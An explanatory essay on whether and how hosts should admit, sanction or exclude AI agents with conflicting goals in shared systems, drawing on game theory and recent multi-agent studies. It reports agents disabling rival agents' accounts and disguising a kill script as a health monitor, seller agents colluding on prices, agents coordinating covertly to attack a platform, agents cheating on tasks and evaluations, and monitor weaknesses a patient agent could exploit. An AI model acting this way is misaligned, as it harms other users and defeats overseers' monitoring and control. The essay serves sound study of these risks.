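# Admitting and excluding AI agents with conflicting objectives in shared multi-agent systems

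## What does it mean to admit an AI agent to a shared system, or to exclude it?

An AI agent is a program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal. Most recent agents run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and people use them to buy, sell, negotiate and write software. These agents increasingly meet in shared systems, such as marketplaces, social networks, pools of common resources and joint projects. Because they work for different people, their goals partly conflict. Somebody has to decide which agents may enter, what they may do there, and when an agent must leave. Computer scientists have studied versions of this problem for more than two decades, mostly with much simpler programs, and took many of their ideas from research on how human communities manage common resources.

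### Five agents and a lake

Suppose five fishing companies share a lake, and each has an agent decide how much to catch. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) simulated such a lake with language-model agents in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Their lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and at the end of each month the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit. If the five agents take 10 tons each from a full lake, the remaining 50 double back to 100. If one agent takes 20 tons while the others take 10, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. The same catch the next month leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons, but the lake has only 40.

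Each company in this example is an *operator*, the person or organisation that deploys an agent and on whose behalf it acts. (Economists and some AI researchers use the word "principal".) A lake authority that runs the fishery and can set its rules is the *host*. On a shopping site, the host is the company that owns the site, and some systems have no host. An agent's *objective* is the goal it pursues, which here is perhaps to catch as much fish as possible for its company. An objective *conflicts* when pursuing it makes it harder for another member to reach its own goal, or works against the purpose of the system. All five objectives conflict by this definition, because any fish that one company lands are no longer available to the others.

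A *norm* is a rule that an agent can break, such as "take no more than 10 tons a month". Conduct that breaks a norm is a *violation*, and a *sanction* is a penalty imposed on an agent for a violation, such as a fine. *Disruption* is conduct that impairs how the system works, whether or not it breaks a norm. An agent that buries the monthly discussion under thousands of messages disrupts the fishery even if there is no rule about messages.

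An agent's behaviour can differ from what its objective would suggest. Piatti and colleagues gave four agents three months to settle into moderate habits, then added a fifth that was instructed to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. Across the lake and two similar scenarios, the share of runs in which the resource lasted the full twelve months fell from 53.3 to 33.3 percent, a difference of three runs in fifteen. With so few runs and a model from 2024, the size of the effect means little today. One run is more instructive than the average, because the newcomer took a large catch in its first month and then cut back after talking with the other four, although nobody had changed its objective.

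### Closed and open systems

If one company had designed all five agents, the conflict would be a design fault, and the company could give them a common goal and rewrite any agent that misbehaved. Such a system is *closed*. In an *open* multi-agent system, agents built by different parties can join and leave. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) distinguishes the two by whether membership changes. In a closed system the number of agents stays constant and all of them start together, while in an open one agents come and go, possibly without telling anyone.

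Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis, in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, add that the members of an open system are of unknown origin and have no common goal, so its designers must expect both deliberate and accidental violations. They also take openness to mean that there is no central controller. A marketplace has an owner, but it is open in the respect that matters for admission, because the owner did not build the agents that turn up.

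A system is also open if the goals, preferences or capabilities of agents already inside it can change. *PLATO* (2026), a paper on agents that must cope with changing teams and tasks, calls this "frame openness" and lists it alongside the arrival and departure of agents. An operator can give its agent new instructions at any time, and a host that checked the agent's objective at admission would then be relying on outdated information.

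### Why conflicting goals cause trouble

The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two of the fishing agents, A and B, can each either keep to the limit or overfish. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B keeps to the limit | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A overfishes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps to the limit, A gets 3 for keeping to it too and 5 for overfishing. If B overfishes, A gets 0 for keeping to the limit and 1 for overfishing. B faces the same choice, so each does better by overfishing whatever the other does. Both therefore overfish and get 1 each, when they could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each freedom for testifying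 against the other.

Both agents in the table do just what their operators would want. This is why Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning every agent with its own operator is not enough to prevent conflict when the operators' interests diverge.

The same table can illustrate how the threat of exclusion might deter overfishing. Suppose the two agents meet repeatedly, with a fixed probability *p* that another round follows, and the host expels any agent that overfishes. If its partner keeps to the limit, an agent that also does so earns 3 per round, or an expected total of 3/(1 − *p*), while an agent that overfishes earns 5 once and then nothing. Keeping to the limit therefore earns more on average when *p* is above 0.4. This assumes that the host notices every violation and that an expelled agent can't return under another name or fish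 elsewhere.

With more than two parties the usual model is the public goods game. The textbook chapter UEN Pressbooks' *Some Classic Simultaneous-Move Games* has a version with four players, who may each put money into a pot that the organiser doubles and divides equally. A player who contributes a dollar gets 50 cents of it back, and so does everyone else. Pitt and colleagues write the general case as

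*u*ᵢ = (α/*n*) · Σ*r*ⱼ + β(1 − *r*ᵢ),

where *u*ᵢ is the payoff of player *i*, *n* is the number of players, *r*ⱼ is the share of its resources (between 0 and 1) that player *j* contributes, and α and β are the weights of the public and the private payoff. The dilemma exists when α is greater than β but α/*n* is smaller than β. In the four-player game α is 2 and β is 1. If all four contribute a dollar, each ends with $2. If one holds back, that player ends with $2.50 and the other three with $1.50. If nobody contributes, each keeps $1.

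The player who holds back is a *free rider*, an agent that benefits from a shared good without contributing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that an agent can also contribute by leaving something alone. The lake is an example. If one agent takes 20 tons a month and the other four cut their catch to 7.5 tons each to save the stock, the total is 50 tons and the lake survives. The free rider gets double the fair share for as long as the others put up with it.

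### Two ways to uphold a norm

The host of the lake could fit every boat with a net that closes at 10 tons. This is *regimentation*, which means designing the system so that an agent cannot carry out the forbidden action. The host could instead impose a sanction, such as a fine on any agent that lands more than 10 tons. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) describes the difference using the possible histories of a system. Regimentation makes some histories impossible, whereas a sanction leaves them all possible but penalizes the bad ones.

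Regimentation looks like the better choice wherever it is available, since a host that prevents violations doesn't need to detect or punish them. But it often isn't available. *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on institutional design, notes that regimentation requires either a barrier that can be built or direct control over how an agent is programmed, and the host of an open system doesn't have that control. Regimentation also leaves no room for exceptions, such as speeding in an emergency.

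The rule itself may also be wrong. Dell'Anna and colleagues imagine a 10-kilometre road with a speed limit of 15 kilometres an hour, whose designer wants no car to spend more than 35 minutes on it. At the speed limit, the trip takes 40 minutes. If the penalty for speeding were a fine, some drivers would break the limit, and the designer could see that this serves the road's purpose better. With speed limiters in every car, no driver could meet the 35-minute target.

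Sanctions need more machinery, because somebody has to notice the violation, judge it and carry out the penalty. The enforcer may fail too. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent called Alice misses a deadline and incurs a fine. A second agent, Bob, has two seconds to collect the fine, and the system removes Bob if it is not collected in time.

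Excluding an agent for a violation is a sanction, but it works by regimentation because it takes away the agent's ability to act at all. Exclusion is therefore only as effective as the barrier that enforces it. In the institution that Pitt and colleagues describe, a non-member's request for resources has no effect, but that does not physically stop the non-member from taking them. For example, an agent expelled from a group that shares a lake can go on fishing without asking if the lake has no fence.

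### Degrees of exclusion

*Exclusion* means denying an agent participation, which a host can do partially or temporarily. The mildest form limits permissions, so the agent stays but may only read the discussion, or fish only on certain days. *Suspension* withdraws participation temporarily. Pitt and colleagues apply it to a first offence, and the member cannot request resources until an officer restores that power. The offence stays on the record, and a second one can lead to *expulsion*, the permanent loss of membership. They took this scale from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who identified graduated sanctions as one feature of communities that had sustained shared resources for a long time.

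*Ostracism* is exclusion without a central decision, in which members each refuse to deal with an agent. How much this harms the agent depends on what the members control. On a marketplace, an agent can do nothing if nobody will trade with it. At the lake, an ostracized agent can still fish, but the others no longer talk to it.

Refusing entry is in one way the gentlest measure, since the agent loses nothing it already had. It is also the measure for which a host has the least evidence, because the agent has not yet acted inside the system. The host has to go by the agent's objective, its operator, or its record elsewhere. Such a refusal is not a sanction, because no violation has occurred.

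A group can also expel an agent that has broken no rule. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a variant of the fishery in which the lake deteriorates until it yields 28 units a round, while each of the five agents needs 7 units to stay in the game. The lake can then support only four agents, and whichever member the group removes may have kept every rule.

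### Who decides

At the lake, the host might decide alone, as the owners of commercial platforms usually do. Pitt and colleagues instead give the decision to members with special roles. A gatekeeper admits newcomers, either automatically when they meet fixed criteria or at its own discretion. To exclude a member, the system uses either a vote of the members or the judgement of a single officer. In the model, that officer has the power to expel any member, meaning that the expulsion will take effect, but it has permission to do so only once the member's offences have reached the threshold. An officer that expels an innocent member therefore breaks a norm itself, which gives the other members grounds for a complaint against it.

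A leader can be useful without the power to exclude agents. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), agents in a shared-resource simulation elected a leader by plurality vote. The leader proposed a policy, saw what everyone had caught and opened the discussion, but each agent chose its own catch in private and the leader could not expel anyone. Still, elected leadership raised survival time by 128.6 percent, which suggests that a group can make some progress through persuasion before it needs a power to exclude. The leader could also misreport the catches, including its own.

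Rehm's agents hold more power, because they write laws as short computer programs, pass them by majority vote, and can use them to remove a member. In one variant, a single agent enacts laws without asking the others. A vote protects members from an officer's arbitrary decisions, but the voters who remain gain from an expulsion whether or not the accused did anything wrong. The lake supports 10 tons per agent with five agents and 12.5 with four.

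If a system has no host, officer or vote, each member can only decide for itself which others to deal with, so exclusion takes the form of ostracism.

### Which failures exclusion could address

Hammond and colleagues divide failures in groups of agents into three types. *Miscoordination* is failure among agents that have the same goal. *Conflict*, which they define broadly, is any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could be improved for some of them without making the others worse off, such as an emptied lake. *Collusion* is cooperation that people do not want, such as sellers jointly keeping prices high.

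Exclusion does little to solve miscoordination, because there may be no offender to exclude. In an experiment by Hammond and colleagues, one model had learned to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training, though neither was a bad driver. Requiring every newcomer to learn the local convention before entry might help.

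Exclusion can help most when agents' objectives conflict, particularly when one agent does far more damage than the others. If all the agents face the payoffs in the table above, removing A achieves less than it seems to, because A's replacement will have the same reason to overfish. Most of the benefit then has to come from the threat of exclusion, which lowers the payoff the remaining agents can expect from overfishing.

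Colluding agents are hard to exclude partly because they are hard to detect, since they tend to hide what they do or collude without communicating. Excluding them can also leave too few competitors. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which the adoption of pricing algorithms raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. Expelling one of the two would leave a monopoly. Colluders can also use the power to exclude for their own benefit. Sellers that have settled on a high price could refuse to deal with an agent that undercuts them, or vote it out.

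## Is a conflicting objective reason enough to refuse entry?

When members serve different people, a conflicting objective can't by itself justify refusing entry. The fishing companies at the lake all have conflicting objectives, so a host that refused every such conflict could admit only one of them. Under the same rule, a marketplace could have only one seller of each product. But some conflicts are much more dangerous than others, and a host might reasonably refuse an agent because of the kind of conflict it brings.

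### Four kinds of conflict

The simplest conflict of objectives is rivalry for a fixed reward, as when two agents bid for a contract that only one can win. Hammond and colleagues note that agents seeking the same prize do not share an objective in the relevant sense, whereas members of a team that wins or loses together do. Systems are often designed for such rivalry. A company that invites bids wants the bidders to compete, so it would make no sense to exclude one for wanting the contract.

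Agents with conflicting objectives may attack each other instead of competing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a case in which the company gave three copies of one of its Claude models the job of rewriting the same server software, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The agents soon disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that found and killed competing programs. With the model Mythos 5, 98 percent of the 120 runs still ended in a truce, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The tasks were equally incompatible in every run, so the difference must come from how the models handled the conflict.

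In the second kind of conflict, agents want different things but can both gain from dealing with each other. If a buyer values an item at 100 and the seller values it at 60, they disagree about the price, but any price in between leaves both better off. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from traffic. One car wants to cross several busy lanes, and another would let it into its lane if it could count on the first car to keep moving and not stay there. The first car needs a way to make a credible commitment, which a rule with a penalty might provide. Refusing entry to either party would prevent both from gaining.

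The third kind, the free rider, may have the same objective as every other agent, which is to get as much as possible for its operator, and differ only in its conduct. It also wants what the system provides, so a host can influence it by threatening to take that away.

This is not true of the fourth kind, an agent that gains when the system fails. Suppose a group of agents reviews security alerts and decides which ones a human should see. An intruder would benefit from planting an agent that always votes to dismiss them. Expulsion deterred overfishing in the earlier calculation because an expelled agent lost its future catch, but an agent that wants the fishery to close would lose only the chance to do more damage. A host that knew an applicant was of this kind would have good reason to refuse it entry for its objective alone.

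### The case for screening on goals

One argument for checking goals at entry is that some harms happen before any sanction can be applied. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a resource game in which the stock cannot recover from zero. If every player harvests intensively in the first round, the stock is gone before a fine in the second round could protect it. An agent might also use its access to disable enforcement. In Anthropic's experiment, some agents ended the conflict by removing the others' administrator rights. A host that lost its rights this way could not expel anyone.

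Another argument is that a capable agent may comply only while someone is watching, or may hide what it does. One of Anthropic's agents named its program-killing script to look like a system health monitor. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) shows a more general weakness of monitoring, both in simulations and in theory. A control chart raises an alarm when behaviour leaves its normal range. A fixed range also flags agents that are merely learning, while a range that adapts to recent behaviour misses an agent that gets worse slowly enough. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. A patient agent with a harmful goal could exploit it, which is a reason to look for the goal before the agent enters.

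Goals predict conduct to some extent. Willis and colleagues asked three small models to write strategies for users with either a selfish or a collective attitude, and tested each strategy against every possible history of a short public goods game. Claude Haiku 4.5's collective strategies cooperated 68 percent of the time and its selfish ones 8 percent. The figures were 67 and 9 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini, and 39 and 14 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

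Selfish strategies can also spread. In a further simulation, 512 users tended to copy the model and attitude of peers who earned more. When the agents played in groups of 64, selfish strategies came to dominate, and total earnings in the public goods game fell to 4 percent of the way from the worst possible outcome to the best, compared with 65 percent in groups of four. A host that admits everyone could therefore see its population become more selfish. But the players in these games were anonymous, could not communicate and faced no sanctions, so the result mainly shows what happens if a host does nothing after admitting agents.

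### The case against

A host knows an applicant's goal only from what the operator declares, and an operator with a harmful goal will declare a harmless one. Even an honest declaration doesn't settle how the agent will behave. In a study by Willis and colleagues, the same collective attitude produced 68 percent cooperation from one model and 39 percent from another. Their models wrote each strategy as a fixed program, which a developer can read and test before using it. This avoids the problem in simple games, but most agents built on language models decide what to do as they run.

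Agents with a common goal can also come into conflict. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), every agent had the same group objective, such as agreeing on a leader, so all of them would have passed a check for conflicting goals. Once they knew which model family each of them belonged to, they split into factions along those lines, took longer to decide and succeeded less often.

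An agent may also behave differently among other agents than it did in a test. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, studied groups of 12 agents reviewing security alerts. For one pair of alerts, an agent deciding alone was about 4 percentage points more likely to dismiss one than the other. In a group, the gap grew to 28 points and the other alert became the more likely to be dismissed. In a separate Anthropic study of simulated consultancies and software teams, teams of agents reached less ethical but more effective solutions than a single agent did. Having one owner for all the agents doesn't remove the problem. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) assumes that a single organisation configures every agent, and still warns that individually safe agents may not be safe together.

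A check at entry cannot reveal a goal that an agent does not yet have. While taking a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents coordinated through a hidden message board and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson notes that the group's goal remained unambitious, to get the answers to the test, and that at least one agent justified continuing because its peers were doing it. Anderson infers that goals that arise only in a particular context can be dangerous, because many agents may adopt them at once. OpenAI had turned off some monitoring for the test and used models with weaker refusals, so we can't infer much from this case about how often this would happen elsewhere.

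Screening can also make a group worse off when it works, because some selfish agents are useful. Willis and colleagues include a game in which a group avoids a disaster if at least half its members contribute. With four players, each gets 2 if the disaster is avoided, and anyone who doesn't contribute keeps 1 more. If exactly two contribute, the group earns 10 in total. If all four do, it earns 8, because two of the contributions were unnecessary. In the simulations, groups did best with about half collective and half selfish strategies, and groups with only collective strategies contributed too much.

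Refusing entry to agents with conflicting objectives can also reduce competition. Anthropic put between three and eight seller agents with identical costs in a market and gave them a private channel. By the third round they had agreed on minimum prices, and without the channel they still matched each other's prices to the penny using the public listings. This market needs a newcomer determined to take the others' customers, even though its objective conflicts with theirs.

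A host that selects for harmony may also turn away agents with useful facts, since it may not be able to tell whether an agent disagrees because of its goal or because of what it knows. Groups of agents already make poor use of facts that only some members have. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four had to choose between two options, and the facts favouring the better one were scattered among the members. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time and groups of other models between 17 and 36 percent, while a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The agents in this experiment had the same goal and differed only in what they knew.

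### Rules for agents that will never agree

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) argues that living together does not require shared goals. It proposes treating disagreement as permanent, and criticises the assumption, which it finds in much work on AI alignment, that rational agents with enough time and information would eventually agree on a single ethics. On this account, conventions, norms and institutions hold societies together. For example, members of opposing parties in a legislature can pass laws together without agreeing on values, provided they follow the procedure. Some people obey a rule because they consider the procedure legitimate, and others because the state would force them, because it suits them, or out of habit.

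Leibo and colleagues want communities to set their own norms for AI systems, systems to learn from sanctions what is acceptable, and several overlapping bodies to share authority. They expect some agents to seek power and think that trying to remove the motive from each agent may be hopeless, so they would rather build institutions that prevent any one agent or coalition from becoming dominant. They write about AI in society generally, but their view fairly clearly implies that a host deciding whom to admit should spend less effort on finding out what an agent wants and more on rules, monitoring and penalties.

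This does not mean that a host must admit every agent. Leibo and colleagues accept that pluralist societies depend on widely shared condemnation of certain extreme acts, which protects coexistence. An agent that aims to collapse the system would be hard to accommodate on those terms, although how far a host must tolerate the intolerant is a difficult question.

This approach is weak because it needs agents that respond to sanctions. Leibo and colleagues ask what happens when AI systems can manipulate the feedback or ignore it. They propose designing decentralised feedback mechanisms that become stronger when someone tries to manipulate them. That property would be valuable, but they don't explain how to obtain it. Until somebody does, the first argument for screening still applies to any agent capable of locking out its host.

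### A test with six models

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) comes close to testing this view for ordinary selfish agents. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues gave every agent the same goal, to maximise its own total earnings, and varied the institutions around it.

Five agents play the public goods game for 20 rounds. Each receives 20 tokens a round, and the game multiplies the common pot by 1.6 and splits it equally, so a contributed token returns only 0.32 to its contributor. If everyone gives everything, each agent ends the round with 32 tokens. If one agent gives nothing while the others give everything, it ends with 45.6 and the others with 25.6.

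In most versions, one agent serves as manager. It sees what each agent contributed, while the others see only the total, and it can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment. Each token it spends takes 3 from the target. A free rider gains 13.6 tokens by holding back, so the manager can make free riding unprofitable by spending 5 tokens on each free rider, which it can do for two of them but not three. In the elected version, the agents choose a manager every five rounds and can send public and private messages.

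Seyedin and colleagues first tested each model in a group of its own copies, with no manager and no messages. They counted an agent as cooperating in a round if it contributed anything. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 100 percent of cases, GPT-4o in 99.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96, DeepSeek V3 in 64, Grok 3 in 16 and Qwen Plus in none. Since all six had the same goal, a host that screened on goals would have had to admit all of them or none.

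The researchers then mixed the models in groups of five, leaving out a different one of the six each time. Under an elected manager, all six groups reached 99 to 100 percent cooperation, and Qwen contributed an average of 18.96 tokens out of 20. Without a manager, cooperation was 99.5 percent in the group without Qwen and between 80.5 and 90 percent in the five groups with it. Where those groups also included Grok, both models' contributions fell towards zero by the last round. In an additional group, four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent contributing, and cooperation was 99.5 percent. Seyedin and colleagues conclude that peers can contain one defector in a group of five, but cannot contain two without an enforcer.

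Their own figures don't quite support such a neat limit. The mixture without Grok also contained only one habitual defector, Qwen, but the group's cooperation rate was 85.5 percent, lower than in two of the four mixtures with both defectors. The choice of peers around a defector seems to matter as well as the number of defectors.

The study also overstates the effect of managers in single-model groups. It reports that Grok went from 16 to 100 percent once a manager could punish it, but the agents in the managed groups could also talk. Grok groups that could talk but had no manager reached 95 percent. Qwen groups reached 62 percent with talk alone and 56 to 76 percent with a manager. The comparison between mixed groups isolates the manager's effect better because the agents could talk in both versions. In those groups, the manager added 9 to 19.5 percentage points whenever Qwen was present.

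The numbers are rough, since the mixed groups without a manager had only two trials each, and Gemini cooperated 96 percent of the time in one experiment and 55.5 percent in another under conditions that should have been the same. All six models are also well behind current ones. The broad result still supports Leibo and colleagues, because agents with purely selfish instructions cooperated almost completely once they had a way to talk and someone who could penalise them. But none of these agents had the objective of making the game fail, so the experiment doesn't weaken the case for refusing entry to an agent that does.

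Enforcement did not make the agents honest either. When the other agents could see whom the manager punished, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke none of their promises about contributions. When punishment was anonymous, they broke between 2.0 and 4.3 percent. Qwen broke about 21 percent in both versions. The manager could see every contribution in both, so this is weaker evidence than it may seem that agents cheat when unobserved.

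### What an admission is worth

How much a host should care about goals at entry depends on how quickly it can remove an agent that turns out to be harmful. Suppose a system runs for 20 rounds. A compliant entrant adds 10 a round, a harmful one costs 50 a round, and 30 percent of applicants are harmful, but the host can't tell which. If it removes harmful agents after three rounds, the average value of admitting an applicant is

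0.7 × (20 × 10) − 0.3 × (3 × 50) = 140 − 45 = 95.

If it never removes them, the value is

0.7 × (20 × 10) − 0.3 × (20 × 50) = 140 − 300 = −160.

Refusing all applicants is worth 0, so the host should admit them all in the first case and none in the second. The break-even point is just after nine rounds. The table shows the same calculation for other shares of harmful applicants.

| Share of harmful applicants | Removal after 3 rounds | Removal after 9 rounds | No removal |
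|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 165 | 135 | 80 |
| 30 percent | 95 | 5 | −160 |
| 50 percent | 25 | −125 | −400 |

A test of applicants' goals might catch 80 percent of the harmful applicants but also turn away 20 percent of the compliant ones. If 30 percent of applicants are harmful and the host removes them after three rounds, this test raises the value from 95 to 103, which may be too small a gain to justify running it. If the host never removes them, the test raises the value from −160 to 52, which makes it worthwhile to admit applicants. A poorer test, which catches 60 percent of the harmful applicants and turns away 30 percent of the compliant ones, lowers the value from 95 to 80 with the same quick removal, so a host with good enforcement is better off not screening.

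These figures assume the damage is spread evenly over time. If a harmful agent did all 1,000 of its damage in the first round, removing it after three rounds would save nothing and the value would be −160 again. The figures also assume the damage stops when the agent leaves. Magistrali and Shani tested something like this by replacing six of their 12 alert reviewers with agents that always voted to dismiss. After they removed these attackers, the remaining agents' average behaviour returned close to its original level. But in all four runs in which the remaining agents simply carried on, the share voting to dismiss later rose back above the level the researchers had defined as capture. The model was small and old, and the researchers had told the agents to match their partners, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere.

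Quick removal also has a drawback, because a host that acts after three rounds has little evidence and will expel some compliant agents. If it expels 20 percent of them at that point, the value of admission drops from 95 to about 71. Helm and colleagues describe a trade-off that suggests a host can't easily avoid this by choosing a better monitor.

A host can also admit newcomers with limited permissions. Suppose that for the first three rounds a compliant entrant can add only 5 a round and a harmful one can do only 10 in damage, after which the host removes the harmful ones. The value of admission is then about 120, compared with 95 for full access from the start. This works only if harmful agents behave harmfully during the trial. If they behave well for three rounds and then do full damage for three more before the host removes them, the value is 89, and the host would have done slightly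 better by granting full access from the start.

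## What can be checked at entry, and what stops an excluded agent from returning?

Expelling a harmful agent protects a system only if the agent stays out. If the agent's operator can open a new account in a minute, the agent can return almost as soon as the host removes it. A host therefore wants to know how an applicant is likely to behave and whether it has already expelled that applicant under another name.

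In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give a fairly complete list of conditions that a host could set. They worry mainly that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do, may first emerge from many narrower agents that trade skills with each other. They want such agents to trade in a controlled market partly sealed off from the internet. They acknowledge that many of their proposed measures don't fully exist yet.

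### Five conditions for entry

The most basic condition for entry is a lasting identity. Each agent would have a cryptographic key, and a central directory would link that key to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. The agent signs its messages with the secret part of the key, and anyone can check the signature against the public part. The host can then tell whether two requests come from the same key holder, and knows whom to bill, sue or ban. But the host learns almost nothing about the agent itself, since an operator can replace the model behind a key overnight and the signatures will still be valid.

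Tomašev and colleagues want agents to hold a safety certificate before entry, showing that they meet minimum standards such as resisting malicious inputs and stopping when an authorised overseer interrupts them. Agents would have to renew their certificates as tests improve. But a certificate only shows that one version of the agent passed a particular test on a particular date. Renewal limits how old this evidence can get, but it doesn't help if the operator changes the agent's instructions the day after the test.

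Special hardware might reveal such a change. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes tying each agent's identity to a secure chip that certifies which code the agent runs. This working paper comes from a foundation that promotes its own crypto token for the purpose, so it is better read as an example of a design than as evidence that the design works. Even a perfect chip would only show which program is running, and the host may still not know what that program will do.

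An agent would also register a role, such as data analyst, and the market would give it only the tools and data that the role requires. This is regimentation, and it relies less on trust than the other conditions do, because a malicious analyst can't run code that its role doesn't allow. The analyst could still falsify its analysis, and a fishing agent at the lake could still abuse the permission to fish that its role requires.

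Reputation thresholds make access depend on evidence of what an agent has done. Newcomers have no record, so a host that requires a good one for everything will never admit anyone new. An agent can also build up a good record on small deals and then cheat on a large one. If the reports behind a record are inaccurate, the record will be too.

Finally, an agent would pay a deposit before taking on a high-consequence task, and lose it if an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently. The deposit is meant to change the agent's incentives, though it reveals little about what the agent wants. Whether it works depends on the size of the deposit and the accuracy of the overseer.

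### Why safer agents may lose business

Tomašev and colleagues worry that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive to run, so that careful agents lose business to careless ones. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose a careful job is worth 20 to buyers and costs the operator 12, while a careless job is worth 8 and costs 6. If buyers can't tell the agents apart, they will pay at most the average value. If half the agents are careful, that average is 14, and everyone can stay in business. If a quarter are careful, the average is 11, so careful agents lose money on every job and leave. Buyers will then pay no more than 8.

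Their remedy is to make certificates valuable. In the example, buyers would pay up to 20 for a job by an agent they knew to be careful, so its operator could afford to spend up to 8 per job on certification. But this works only if careless agents fail the test. If they pass as often as careful ones, buyers learn nothing from the certificate, and it only adds to everyone's costs. Tomašev and colleagues themselves note that the risks of a complex task are often hard to estimate in advance.

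### How well tests predict conduct

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives some idea of what a host can learn from testing agents. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaging the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a case that could arise in any shared system. An agent had to free up space in a file store used by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team still needed and finished without filing a report.

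Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. Gray Swan found cheating in 0.8 percent of runs with GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 percent with Gemini 4 Neon. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A host can reasonably treat agents built on GPT-6.2 Astra differently from those built on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Smaller gaps mean less, since Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 4.1 percent.

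Even the best score is above zero. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes the company's argument that small rates add up because agents have many chances to cheat each day. If an agent cheats on 0.8 percent of its opportunities, independently each time, it has a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At a rate of 4.1 percent, the chance is 98 percent. A host that expelled every agent at its first offence would eventually expel nearly all of them, so the scores are probably more useful for deciding how closely to watch an agent than for deciding whether it is honest.

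A second test found similar results at the extremes, but the results depended heavily on the task. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents difficult work in ten categories and planted an opportunity to cheat in most of them. In one task, the agent must use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, while the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the pointer is allowed, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7, with Gemini 3.8 Flash at 75 percent.

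The rates varied just as widely within a single model, depending on the kind of work. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every knowledge-work episode but in only 2 percent of board games. GPT-6 Sol always cheated at creative writing and never at software engineering. Opus 5.5, the best overall, cheated 62 percent of the time in mathematical research. A host that refused every agent whose model scored above 10 percent would admit Opus 5.5 if it used Gray Swan's test but reject it if it used CheatBench. The host would do better to test applicants on the kind of work they will do in its system. Phan and colleagues also warn that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the planted opportunities to cheat.

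The wording of the instructions also affects how much agents cheat, and in an open system the operator writes them. In one chess task, agents were originally told to beat the best current chess algorithms. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues instead asked them to demonstrate chess ability against other players. Telling agents to do their own work often reduced cheating, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told this.

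An agent that passes an entry test without pressure can also behave worse under pressure. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes an experiment in which agents chose between a safe method that kept failing and a harmful one that worked. On average, models chose the harmful method 18.6 percent of the time without pressure and 46.9 percent under it. OpenAI's o3 rose from 2.2 to 10.5 percent under pressure, and to 40.3 percent when the harmful tool also had an innocent name. These models are now old and the rates have probably changed, but a market with deadlines and rivals would put agents under pressure that an entry test may lack.

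Agents may also cheat on the entry test, so an examiner has to look at how an applicant passed. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describe how agents can use their tools to cheat on evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to read each model's full record of reasoning and actions. It treats the resulting cheating rates as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out.

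The opposite worry is that agents behave well only because they suspect a test. Phan and colleagues found that agents cheated no less often in episodes where they voiced this suspicion. This is mildly reassuring, but an agent could suspect a test without writing it down.

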